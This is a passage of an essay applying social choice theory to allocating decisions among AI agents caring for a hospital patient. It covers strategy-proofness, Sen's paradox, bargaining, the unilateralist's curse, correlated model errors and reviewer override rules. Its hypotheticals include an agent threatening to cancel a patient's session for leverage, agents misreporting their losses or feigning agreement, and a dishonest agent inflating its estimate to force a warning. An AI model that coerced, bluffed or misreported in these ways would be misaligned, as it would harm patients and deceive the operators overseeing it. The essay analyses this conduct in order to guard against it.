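where A¹ is A's ranking of the options for decision 1, and the rule f¹ looks at nothing except the two agents' rankings for that decision. Each of the smaller rules must itself be strategy-proof. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, a strategy-proof rule for three or more options makes one agent a dictator, provided that agents may rank the options in any order and the rule always adopts a unanimous first choice.

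So if there are three painkiller strengths and three session times, the operator has four strategy-proof rules to choose from. Either agent can own both decisions, which gives two rules, or each agent can own one decision, which gives two more. The median rules described earlier become available only if the operator knows that preferences are single-peaked.

A partition needs slightly less than full separability. An owner only ever uses its first choice, so only that choice has to stay the same whatever the other owners decide. For example, A may think that the strong painkiller is always best, but that the second-best option is the mild one for a morning session and no painkiller for an evening one. Le Breton and Sen found that this condition cannot be weakened further. If agents may have all the preferences that meet it and any others besides, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one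 agent decide everything.

An operator can often restore separability by drawing the domains differently. If the right painkiller depends on the time of the session, the operator can treat the two choices as one decision and give it to one agent. But if many decisions depend on each other, that agent will end up with most of them.

### One book and two readers

A partition can be strategy-proof and still produce a result that every agent dislikes. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives an example with two people and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

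| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, and the Pareto principle requires society to respect unanimous preferences, so society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, so whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher.

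Each use of a right in this example is also as bad as it could be for the other man, who goes from his first choice to his last. This happens to Lewd when Prude refuses to read the book, and to Prude when Lewd reads a book that nobody would otherwise have read.

The two rights don't have to concern the same book. Suppose one person has the final say between p and q, and another has it between r and s. From best to worst, the first ranks the options s, p, q, r and the second ranks them q, r, s, p. Society must prefer p to q because of the first person's right and r to s because of the second's. It must also prefer q to r and s to p, because both people do. These preferences again form a cycle, from p to q to r to s and back to p.

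Sen's theorem therefore shows that no rule can work for every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over even one pair of options each. Some philosophers hoped the conflict might ease if the theorem allowed people to describe the same events in different ways. Mapping Ignorance reports that Hun Chung later proved that individual rights can still conflict with unanimity under that assumption.

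### Two agents and one patient

A and B can get into the same position. Suppose A thinks the strong painkiller is worth 1 point more to the patient's recovery than the mild one, and an evening session 3 points more than a morning one. B thinks the mild painkiller is worth 3 points more than the strong one, and a morning session 1 point more than an evening one. The table shows how many points each agent expects from each plan.

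| | Morning session | Evening session |
|---|---|---|
| Strong painkiller | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 0 |
| Mild painkiller | A: 0, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A chooses the painkiller and B chooses the session time. Whatever the other does, A gains 1 by choosing the strong painkiller over the mild one, and B gains 1 by choosing the morning over the evening. The patient therefore gets the strong painkiller and a morning session, which each agent values at 1, although both value the mild painkiller and an evening session at 3. Letting one agent choose first would not help, because neither agent's best choice depends on the other's.

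The preferences in this table are separable, so the partition is strategy-proof. The result is poor because each agent cares more about the other's decision than about its own. If the operator gave the painkillers to B and the calendar to A, both would get 3 points without negotiating. The operator can reassign these domains without loss because A and B hold them for the patient's benefit. Prude and Lewd can't swap theirs, since a right over what one reads is hardly worth having if somebody else holds it.

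One response to Sen is that what Lewd reads is none of Prude's business, so society should ignore Prude's feelings about it. Sen suggested that liberty may depend on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. This response doesn't help A and B, because the patient's recovery is the business of both, and an agent that stopped caring about the other's decisions would be neglecting her.

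A better reason to doubt the unanimous preference is that the agents hold it on incompatible grounds. A likes the alternative because of the evening session, B likes it because of the mild painkiller, and each thinks the other's reason is wrong. If each agent is right about its own domain, the strong painkiller and the morning session are each worth 1 point, so the partition gives the patient 2 points and the plan both agents prefer gives her none.

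Whether an operator should keep the partition depends on the probability q that an owner is right about its own domain. The owner's choice is worth q × 1 on average and the alternative is worth (1 − q) × 3, so the partition is better only if q is above 0.75. If the operator gave each domain to the agent that knows most about it, as Jensen and Meckling recommend, q might well be that high. If it had no reason for the assignment, q might be nearer 0.5, and the operator should follow the agents' shared preference.

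### When no pair of choices is stable

*A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim* (Gibbard, 1974) gives an example in which the problem arises without any unanimous preference. One of two people wants their choices to match, and the other wants them to differ.

Suppose A chooses when the patient takes her painkiller and B chooses when she exercises. A wants the two at the same time, so that the exercises hurt less. B wants them at different times, so that she notices if she strains her knee. If both are in the morning, B moves the exercises to the evening. A then moves the painkiller to the evening, B moves the exercises back to the morning, and A moves the painkiller back too, which returns them to where they started. In each of the four combinations, one of the agents wants to make a change.

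A deadline would stop the loop, but the agent that chose last would get its way, so both would wait as long as they could. If each agent instead tossed a coin to choose morning or evening, the times would match on half the days, and neither agent could improve its chances by doing anything else. That arrangement is stable in a sense, although neither agent thinks a random schedule is good for the patient.

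Neither agent has separable preferences here, so the guarantee for partitions doesn't apply. Gibbard considered a weaker right, which counts only when its owner prefers one option to another whatever everyone else does. A and B have no such preferences about these times, so with this weaker right their claims no longer contradict each other. But in the table of painkillers and sessions, both agents prefer their own choice unconditionally, so the weaker right applies and still conflicts with what both agents want.

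### Rights as permitted moves

Several critics have accepted Sen's proof but rejected his definition of a right. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights remove some matters from society's control and leave society to choose among the remaining options. On his view, rights do not rank outcomes for society. Suzumura traces a line of work to this observation, including his 1992 paper with Gaertner and Pattanaik. These economists describe a right as a set of permitted moves in a game. A may choose any time for the painkiller and B may choose any time for the session, and every resulting combination respects both rights.

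The two definitions differ when agents choose without seeing each other's choices. Suppose A and B both pick the morning, but B would have picked the evening if it had known about the painkiller. If B's right means that its preference must settle the matter, this outcome violates the right, even though B made its own choice and nobody interfered. If the right is a permitted move, B used it and was unlucky. The second description seems more natural.

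It is also closer to how software permissions work. An operator that gives B access to the calendar lets B make certain changes but doesn't promise B any particular outcome.

Sen's definition does better when one person has to choose on another's behalf. A patient under anaesthetic makes no moves, but a surgeon can still respect or ignore what she would have chosen. Sen defended his definition in 1983, and *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that the defence fails.

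Whichever definition of rights is correct, treating them as permitted moves doesn't change what the agents will do. A and B still end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3, and they still switch back and forth between morning and evening in response to each other. The definition also leaves open which moves to permit. If a smoker and a non-smoker share a railway compartment, one set of rules lets the smoker light up and another requires the neighbour's consent. Both sets of rules make a valid game, so the operator has to choose between them on other grounds, and the agents may later dispute where each domain ends.

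### Waiving a right

Gibbard's own solution was to let rights lapse when using them would backfire. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes it as a libertarian claim that is consistent with Sen's other conditions. Roughly, a person gives up a right if exercising it would let other people's rights, or a unanimous preference, lead to an outcome he likes no better than the one he would get by giving it up.

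Prude has such a reason to give way. If he refuses to read the book, Lewd will use his right to read it, which is Prude's last choice. Prude's claim therefore lapses, the cycle disappears and Prude reads the book, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it.

This solution reconciles rights with unanimity, but it depends on what Lewd would do, so he can manipulate it by lying. Suppose he would most like to make Prude read the book, but would rather leave it unread than read it himself. If he admits this, Prude can safely refuse, and nobody reads it. If he pretends to be eager to read it, Prude gives way and reads it, which is Lewd's first choice.

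Prude also needs some assurance that Lewd will not read the book after him. The Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) notes that two people can read the same book, so Prude must be agreeing to read it only on condition that Lewd doesn't. Lewd would presumably still like to read it once Prude has finished, so Prude's waiver is half of a bargain that has to bind them both.

### Trading rights

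A and B could make such a bargain openly. A would give the patient the mild painkiller, B would move her session to the evening, and each would get 3 points instead of 1. But each could then gain another point by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, since A values the strong painkiller with an evening session at 4, and B values the mild painkiller with a morning session at 4.

To enforce a contract about reading, somebody would have to watch Prude read. A contract between software agents is easier to enforce, because an operator can make both changes take effect together or not at all. Without such a mechanism, the agents might still keep their word if they expected to deal with each other again. Suppose that after one breach they never cooperate again, and that after each case there is a probability d of another like it. Breaking the agreement gains 1 point now and loses 2 points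 in every later case. The expected number of later cases is d / (1 − d), so keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 2d / (1 − d) is at least 1, which is when d is at least 1/3.

The economist Ronald Coase made the general case for bargaining over spillovers in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, noise from a confectioner's machines disturbed a doctor in his consulting room next door. If the doctor has the right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him to put up with the noise, and if the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor can pay him to stop. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the machines run only if they are worth more to the confectioner than quiet is to the doctor, whoever has the right.

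The same reasoning applies to the patient's agents. If A owned both decisions, it would choose the strong painkiller and an evening session, which would give A 4 points and B none. Switching to the mild painkiller would lose A 1 point and gain B 3, so B could offer A something worth 2 points in return. They would again arrive at the mild painkiller and the evening session. Agents that care only about a patient's recovery have little use for money, so B would probably have to offer control over some other decision.

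Bargaining also brings back the incentive to misreport, which a partition had removed. B loses only 1 point if the session moves to the evening. If B claims that it would lose 2.9, A may add a further concession to save the deal. If A exaggerates its own losses too, they may fail to agree on a trade that would have helped them both.

Because A and B disagree about facts, they can also conciliate, unlike Prude and Lewd. A thinks the strong painkiller is 1 point better than the mild one and B thinks it is 3 points worse, so the average is 1 point worse. A thinks the evening is 3 points better than the morning and B thinks it is 1 point worse, so the average is 1 point better. If both adopt these averages, A now wants to give the mild painkiller and B now wants an evening session. Each owner makes the right choice within its own domain, and neither has reason to go back on it.

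This works only if both agents have really changed their minds. If B is pretending, A switches to the mild painkiller, B keeps the morning session, and B gets 4 points by its own reckoning. If the agents disagree about values instead of facts, they still have to bargain.

### Threats by an owner

An owner that can trade its rights can also demand concessions for not misusing them. Suppose B controls the calendar and can therefore cancel the session, and both agents think a cancelled session is 5 points worse for the patient than a morning one. B would never cancel under an ordinary partition, but once the agents are bargaining, it can threaten to cancel unless A switches to the mild painkiller.

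If A refuses and B carries out the threat, each agent gets 1 − 5 = −4 points. If A gives in, A gets 0 and B gets 4. Let p be the probability that B would carry out the threat. Refusing gives A an expected 1 − 5p points, so A should give in if p is above 0.2. B then gains 3 points over the ordinary partition by threatening to harm the patient both agents serve, without giving anything up.

In a single dispute, the threat may not be believable. If A refuses, cancelling takes B from 1 point to −4 as well, so B would do better to back down. B could make the threat believable by setting up a script that cancels automatically whenever A chooses the strong painkiller. If B dealt with A over hundreds of patients, it might also carry out a threat once or twice so that A would take later ones seriously.

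Banning all conditional promises would stop these threats, but it would also prevent the exchange that gave both agents 3 points. An offer and a threat have the same form, "I will do this if you do that", but they can be told apart by comparing the proposed action with what the owner would have done if no deal had been possible. B would have held the session in the morning, so proposing to move it to the evening in exchange for something is an offer, while proposing to cancel it unless A gives something in return is a threat.

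An operator could therefore record each owner's choice before bargaining starts and have the software fall back on that choice if the talks fail. B could still bluff by recording a cancellation at the outset, which would get it 4 points if A gives in and −4 if A refuses. An honest record would probably lead to the exchange worth 3 points, so B does better by bluffing only if A gives in more than seven times out of eight.

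A threat is harder to deal with when the owner presents it as a medical opinion. B might say that it considers exercise unsafe with the strong painkiller and will have to cancel if A prescribes it. That could be true, and A can't tell from the statement alone whether B believes it. The operator could remove the power to cancel from B's domain, but then B couldn't cancel on its own if the patient developed a fever. As a compromise, the operator could let B cancel only when it records a medical reason that someone can check afterwards, such as a temperature reading.

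## Five agents, any of whom could act alone

When B threatened to cancel the patient's session, it was the only agent that could, but operators often give several agents the same power. Suppose three more agents help to look after the knee patient, and any of the five can message her on its own. They learn on Friday that a new scan may show a problem with her knee, but the surgeon won't read it until Monday. A warning now might lead her to rest the joint, or it might frighten her for nothing. All five agents want only what is best for her, and nobody can take back a warning once it is sent.

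Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if each agent acts whenever it judges a step worth taking, the most optimistic agent decides for everybody. The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly overestimates the step's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits before him but had not. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

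The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much. But bidders act for themselves, while the unilateralist's curse affects agents that have no selfish motives.

### How often the bad step goes ahead

Suppose the true value of the early warning is −1, so it would do the patient more harm than good. Each agent's estimate is −1 plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent wrongly favours the warning if its error is above 1. This has a probability of 0.159, so each agent is right about 84 per cent of the time.

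If any one agent may act alone, the patient gets no warning only when all five agents judge correctly. The probability is 0.841⁵, or 0.42, so at least one agent sends the warning in 58 per cent of cases. The figure would be 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty.

The rule's one advantage is that it almost never misses a good step. If the warning were worth +1, nobody would send it only if all five agents badly underestimated it, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

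Giving every agent a veto would prevent many of the bad actions that result from the unilateralist's curse, but the group would then take too few good ones. Suppose the hospital's software sends a warning only when all five agents approve. If the warning is worth +1, each agent approves with probability 0.841, so all five approve in only 42 per cent of cases and at least one blocks it in the other 58. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld.

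### An owner, a vote or an average

The hospital could instead give one of the five agents the sole right to decide. That agent would err in 16 per cent of cases, as any of the five would alone. The error rate falls from 58 per cent whichever agent the hospital chooses, because the other four can no longer add their own mistakes.

The hospital could also collect all five estimates and send the warning if their median is above 0. The median is above 0 when at least three estimates are, so this is the same as a majority vote. With p = 0.159, the probability of at least three mistakes is

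10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.031.

Using the mean lowers the risk further, because averaging five independent errors reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 1/√5, or 0.447. The group goes wrong only if the average error is above 1, which has a probability of 0.013.

Now suppose one agent wants the warning sent whatever it is worth, and reports an estimate of +6. The other four remain honest.

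| Who decides | All five honest | One agent reports +6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 100% |
| One owner, drawn at random | 16% | 33% |
| Median of the estimates | 3% | 12% |
| Mean of the estimates | 1% | 84% |

If any agent may act alone, the dishonest agent can send the warning itself without having to lie. The rule gives agents no reason to misreport, but this doesn't help the patient.

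A random draw makes the dishonest agent the owner one time in five, and the warning then always goes out. An honest owner errs 16 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.159 = 0.33. If the hospital names an owner in advance, the chance of error is 16 per cent if that agent is honest and 100 per cent if it is dishonest. A partition therefore keeps a dishonest agent out of every domain except its own, where nothing restrains it.

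Under the median, the dishonest agent has one vote, so the warning goes out only if at least two of the other four make an honest mistake. The probability of that is 12 per cent. Reporting +600 instead of +6 would make no difference, and Moulin proved that the median has this advantage in general.

The mean has no such protection. The four honest estimates add up to −4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the dishonest agent reports +6, the total of all five is positive whenever the honest total is above −6, which happens 84 per cent of the time. If it reports +10, the total is positive more than 99 per cent of the time. The mean uses all the information in honest estimates, including their size, but this also lets a dishonest agent change the result by reporting a large enough number.

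If d is the probability that one of the five agents is dishonest in this way, the mean fails with probability 0.013 + 0.829d and the median with probability 0.031 + 0.090d. The median is therefore safer when d is above about 2.5 per cent. Few operators could be confident that d is lower than that, especially if any of the agents reads messages from outsiders who might deceive it.

### The principle of conformity

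A vote requires agents to find each other and communicate, which isn't always possible. Bostrom and colleagues propose a more general rule, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, an agent that wants to serve the common good and finds that it could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, until the group would no longer be expected to act too often or too seldom.

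Agents can follow the principle by sharing their data and reasoning before they decide. This may settle the matter, but agents sometimes still disagree after sharing everything they know. In other cases they can't safely share the information, because the dispute is about whether to disclose it.

An agent can correct its own estimate even without communicating with the others. Its decision to send the warning makes a difference only if the other four stay silent, so it should ask what the warning is worth assuming that it is the most optimistic of the five. Careful bidders bid less than they think an item is worth for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the value of a typical step is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1, two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on an estimate above 1.

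With four agents and a step worth −1, this threshold lowers the probability that somebody acts from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. But the group now misses a step worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, which it almost never did before. To choose the right threshold, each agent must know roughly how many others could act and how accurate they are.

In the remaining approach, agents keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide what to do, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". To show that almost any such arrangement would work, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a norm under which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. Nobody would seriously adopt this norm, but it removes the curse because only one person's errors count. They prefer that people follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or at least imagine how one would go. In 1974, American microbiologists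 agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote among everyone able to act may itself be biased, since it can leave out people who never prepared to act because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote is also unstable if the losers can still act. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a nation that wants to vote on cooling the climate but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggest that the others might fairly exclude it. With software, it is easier to stop the losers from acting, because the hospital can hold every warning until the vote is over.

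### Objections to the curse

Some critics think the model makes the agents too naive. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a rational agent won't act on its own judgement if everyone else acts on theirs. Suppose five agents each form an impression of whether a step is good, and each impression is right 75 per cent of the time. If one agent's impression is favourable but the other four stay silent because theirs are unfavourable, the probability that the step is good is only 1 in 28, so the agent should stay silent too.

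But if all of them reason like this, their silence is no longer evidence of their impressions, and each has a reason to act after all. Agents with favourable impressions should therefore act only some of the time, in this example with probability 0.43. The group then takes a bad step 43 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for naive agents, and misses a good one 14 per cent of the time. With a majority vote, it would get either kind of step wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Rational agents suffer less from the curse than naive ones, but they would still do much better to vote, as the post concludes.

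Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, raises another objection. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a principle of conformity might have stopped him, and that it's unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm over history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, goes further and argues that people already face strong pressures to conform, including loyalty and the threat of prison, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

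Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that if earlier societies were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. Neither point shows that dissenters did more harm than good. A commenter on the second post offers the patient's agents a better answer, suggesting that Ellsberg and the officials who kept the secret probably had different aims. In the model, agents share an aim and differ only through error. If a dissenter's colleagues are protecting themselves, their silence is weak evidence about whether disclosure would do good.

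Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks individuals need to be most careful about rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where there may be nobody to catch a mistake later. Sending the patient's warning is more like these cases than like the malaria drug, since she reads the message as soon as it arrives.

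### When the agents make the same mistakes

The advantage of the median and the mean depends on the agents' errors being independent. If all five agents share the same error, they all favour the warning or all oppose it, and every honest rule fails in 16 per cent of cases. The curse disappears because no agent is more optimistic than the rest, but asking five agents is then no better than asking one.

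Language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Pairs from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

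Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models are likely to share more errors than they would by picking at random. This overlap weakens a vote, whatever its cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

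A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into a number of independent opinions. With n agents, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

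Newer and more accurate models still seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding other frontier models and five weaker ones raised this to 3.8, but the larger group's vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5 per cent compared with 93.3. A group's errors can be more varied simply because some members make more of them.

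Applying such measurements to the patient's warning requires data on errors in numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the correlation between errors was 0.59 for two different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. The next table applies these correlations to the five-agent example, assuming every agent is honest.

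| Who decides | Independent errors | Five different models (0.59) | Five copies of one model (0.91) | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 38% | 25% | 16% |
| One owner | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Median | 3% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Mean | 1% | 11% | 15% | 16% |

For the mean, the variance of the group's error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/5. With five different models this is 0.59 + 0.41/5 = 0.67, and with five copies it is 0.93, hardly less than a single agent's variance of 1. The table is only an illustration, because the real errors included far more extreme values than a normal distribution would, and the models had at most 72 billion parameters.

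Five copies of one model are therefore close to one agent with five chances to act. A vote among them reduces mistakes only from 16 to 15 per cent, so the hospital loses almost nothing by naming one copy as the owner. Letting any copy act alone raises mistakes to 25 per cent, because small random differences between their answers give the group more chances to go wrong.

Adding copies doesn't help much either. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, teams of thirty copies typically reduced a single agent's error by 1.7 per cent. Three rounds of debate narrowed the spread of estimates within a team by 93 per cent but left the error the copies shared practically unchanged, so an operator would have been wrong to take the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy.

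Researchers disagree about where the shared errors come from. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) blame training that steers a model towards preferred answers. They found that the correlation between copies of an 8-billion-parameter model was 0.56 before this training and 0.80 after it. Hossain and colleagues used a related method to train three small models to judge replies, and found that the correlation between different judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results could be right, because the experiments used different tasks and the first compared copies of one model while the second compared different models. Similar training text could also give models the same misconceptions.

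Operators can make copies somewhat more varied by giving them different roles. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, but the ten copies were still equivalent to only about two independent forecasters. Mixing models from different families reduced the correlation a little more in their experiments, but *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that mixed groups did not behave as differently as expected in coding, hiring and peer review.

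A vote among copies may still protect against a single dishonest member. Suppose four honest copies share one error and a fifth agent reports +6. The median is then the honest copies' estimate, so the warning goes out in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent when a randomly drawn owner decides and 69 per cent when the agents use the mean. This protection depends on the other copies staying honest, but a message that tricks one copy into wanting the warning sent may well trick the rest.

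### Overlapping permissions

The curse arises when permissions overlap, which a true partition rules out. But permissions can overlap even when each agent seems to have its own domain. Suppose the hospital lets A message the patient about her treatment and B message her about appointments. Either agent could reveal the scan, A because it affects her treatment and B as the reason for keeping Monday free.

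Bostrom and colleagues find the same weakness in national laws. Each government may have clear authority over its own territory, but any technologically advanced country could cool the whole planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. If each decides for itself, the country with the most favourable estimate of cooling's effects sets the temperature for all. An ordinary spillover carries less of this risk because only one agent could have made the decision that affects the others.

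To find overlaps, an operator can list the results that would be hard to reverse and count the agents that could cause each one. For the warning, the operator could let only one agent mention scans, or have the software hold such messages until a majority approves. Overlaps matter less where mistakes are easy to undo, and having several agents able to act may then be worth the occasional error.

Back-up responsibilities of the kind Goodin recommends need particular care. If the owner of the warning hasn't acted by Saturday and any of the other four may then send it, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them will do so wrongly. The owner may have stayed silent because it had correctly decided not to send the warning. The hospital can avoid this by requiring the owner to record its decision either way, and by naming a single deputy who may act only if the owner records no decision.

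## A reviewer that may overrule: where one agent's authority ends

Unlike a deputy, a reviewer acts after the owner has made a decision, and may have the power to replace it. Suppose A chooses the knee patient's exercises and the hospital asks B to review every plan. B might catch a plan that would injure her, or might replace a good plan with a worse one. Whether review does more good than harm depends partly on how well B reviews and partly on which of its objections bind A.

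To separate these two influences, *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) recorded a reviewing model's recommendation and applied each of two rules to it. Any difference between the outcomes therefore came from the rule, not the reviewer.

### One review under two rules

In Ali's tasks, an agent chooses from seven options and should propose the best one that satisfies a fixed constraint. A proposal can be correct, violate the constraint, or satisfy it but be worse than another permitted option. For the patient, the constraint might be the surgeon's order never to bend the knee beyond 90 degrees. A plan that bends it to 100 degrees violates the constraint, while one that stops at 70 degrees but strengthens her leg less than another permitted plan is only suboptimal.

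Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation, which may be to keep the proposal, becomes the final decision whenever a program can read it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation counts only if the reviewer submits a record showing that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the replacement satisfies it. A program checks this record against the task's data. B could therefore replace the 100-degree plan by citing its temperature and offering a plan that stops at 85. B could not replace the 70-degree plan, however weak it was, because that plan does not break the constraint.

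These definitions imply that the gate can never spoil a correct proposal or improve a suboptimal one. The experiment measures how much each fact matters.

In the first set of 96 tasks, each policy was a point in space. Seven imaginary people each had a favourite point, and one of them was guaranteed that the chosen policy would lie within a set distance of theirs. The best option was the permitted one with the smallest total weighted distance to the seven favourites. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed every task three times, once with a correct proposal, once with a suboptimal one and once with a violation. With each model, broad override made 85 of the 96 correct proposals worse, and the gate made none worse. Override changed a suboptimal proposal to the best option only twice with Qwen and six times with Mistral. When the proposal was a violation, the two rules reached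 the best option equally often.

The reviewers may have failed because they gave the constraint too much weight. When Ali had the same models write proposals, 68 of Qwen's 74 suboptimal proposals and 88 of Mistral's 89 were the best option for the protected person. A reviewer with this habit would reject a correct policy for one that was better for the protected person. In an earlier version with only one permitted option, where the habit could do no harm, override produced the right decision about 94 per cent of the time with Qwen and 96 per cent with Mistral.

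Override did better on a second set of 96 tasks, in which the agent had to choose the portfolio of public projects with the largest total benefit while staying within a budget and reaching enough members of a protected group. Override still spoiled many correct proposals, but it also improved many suboptimal ones. The gate blocked those improvements and so lost 51 percentage points with Qwen and 88 with Mistral.

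### The break-even share

Which rule is better depends on how often the first agent is right. Leave violations aside, since the two rules repaired almost the same number. Let c be the share of correct proposals among the rest, s the share of correct proposals that override spoils, and r the share of suboptimal ones that it makes optimal. Override loses c × s and gains (1 − c) × r, so the gate is better when

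c > r / (r + s).

For Qwen on the spatial tasks this is 2 / (2 + 85), or 2.3 per cent.

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled by override | Suboptimal proposals made optimal by override | Gate is better if the correct share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 2.3% |
| Spatial, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 6.6% |
| Portfolio, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 | 46.2% |
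| Portfolio, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 68.3% |

The models' own spatial proposals are a rough test of this calculation. Qwen wrote 8 correct proposals and 74 suboptimal ones. Its correct share of 9.8 per cent is above its threshold, and the gate did better than override by 6 tasks in 96, as expected. Mistral wrote 4 correct proposals and 89 suboptimal ones. Its correct share of 4.3 per cent is below its threshold, and override did better by 2 tasks, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

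The calculation treats every decision other than the best as equally bad. If override replaced an excellent exercise plan with one almost as good, it would score the same as if it had picked a terrible one. The calculation also ignores whether the final decision breaks the constraint. On the portfolio tasks, averaged over the three kinds of proposal, the gate raised the share of decisions that satisfied the constraints by 28.5 percentage points with Qwen and 4.2 with Mistral. An operator that mainly wants to avoid injuries might therefore choose the gate even where override finds the best option more often.

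Perhaps override did badly because the form always asked the reviewer for a recommendation. Ali checked this on 48 of the spatial tasks by giving the reviewer explicit options to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 of the 48 violations, so it avoided doing damage mostly by changing very little. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke a constraint that the original had satisfied. The option to keep a proposal therefore protected the first agent's correct proposals from Qwen but not from Mistral, while the gate would have protected them from both.

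The gate has weaknesses that don't show up when the models are honest. Once a proposal breaks the constraint, the reviewer may substitute any permitted option, including its own favourite. In the test with three choices, Mistral repaired 47 of 48 violations but reached the best option in only nine. If B wanted gentler exercises than the patient needed, a single 91-degree bend would let it rewrite the whole plan. The hospital could prevent this by having B return the plan to A for repair. A can also exploit the gate by choosing whatever suits it below 90 degrees. The earlier 42-minute limit on session length has the same weakness.

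These results come from a single-author preprint that tested two small, compressed open models on synthetic tasks with seven options each. The same model both proposed and reviewed decisions, so its errors in the two roles may have coincided. The formula should carry over to a hospital, though the figures in the table are unlikely to. To use the formula, an operator would first have to measure how often its own reviewer replaces good decisions with bad ones. Few operators would think to do this if they tracked only how many mistakes the reviewer caught.

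### Who decides whose decision it is

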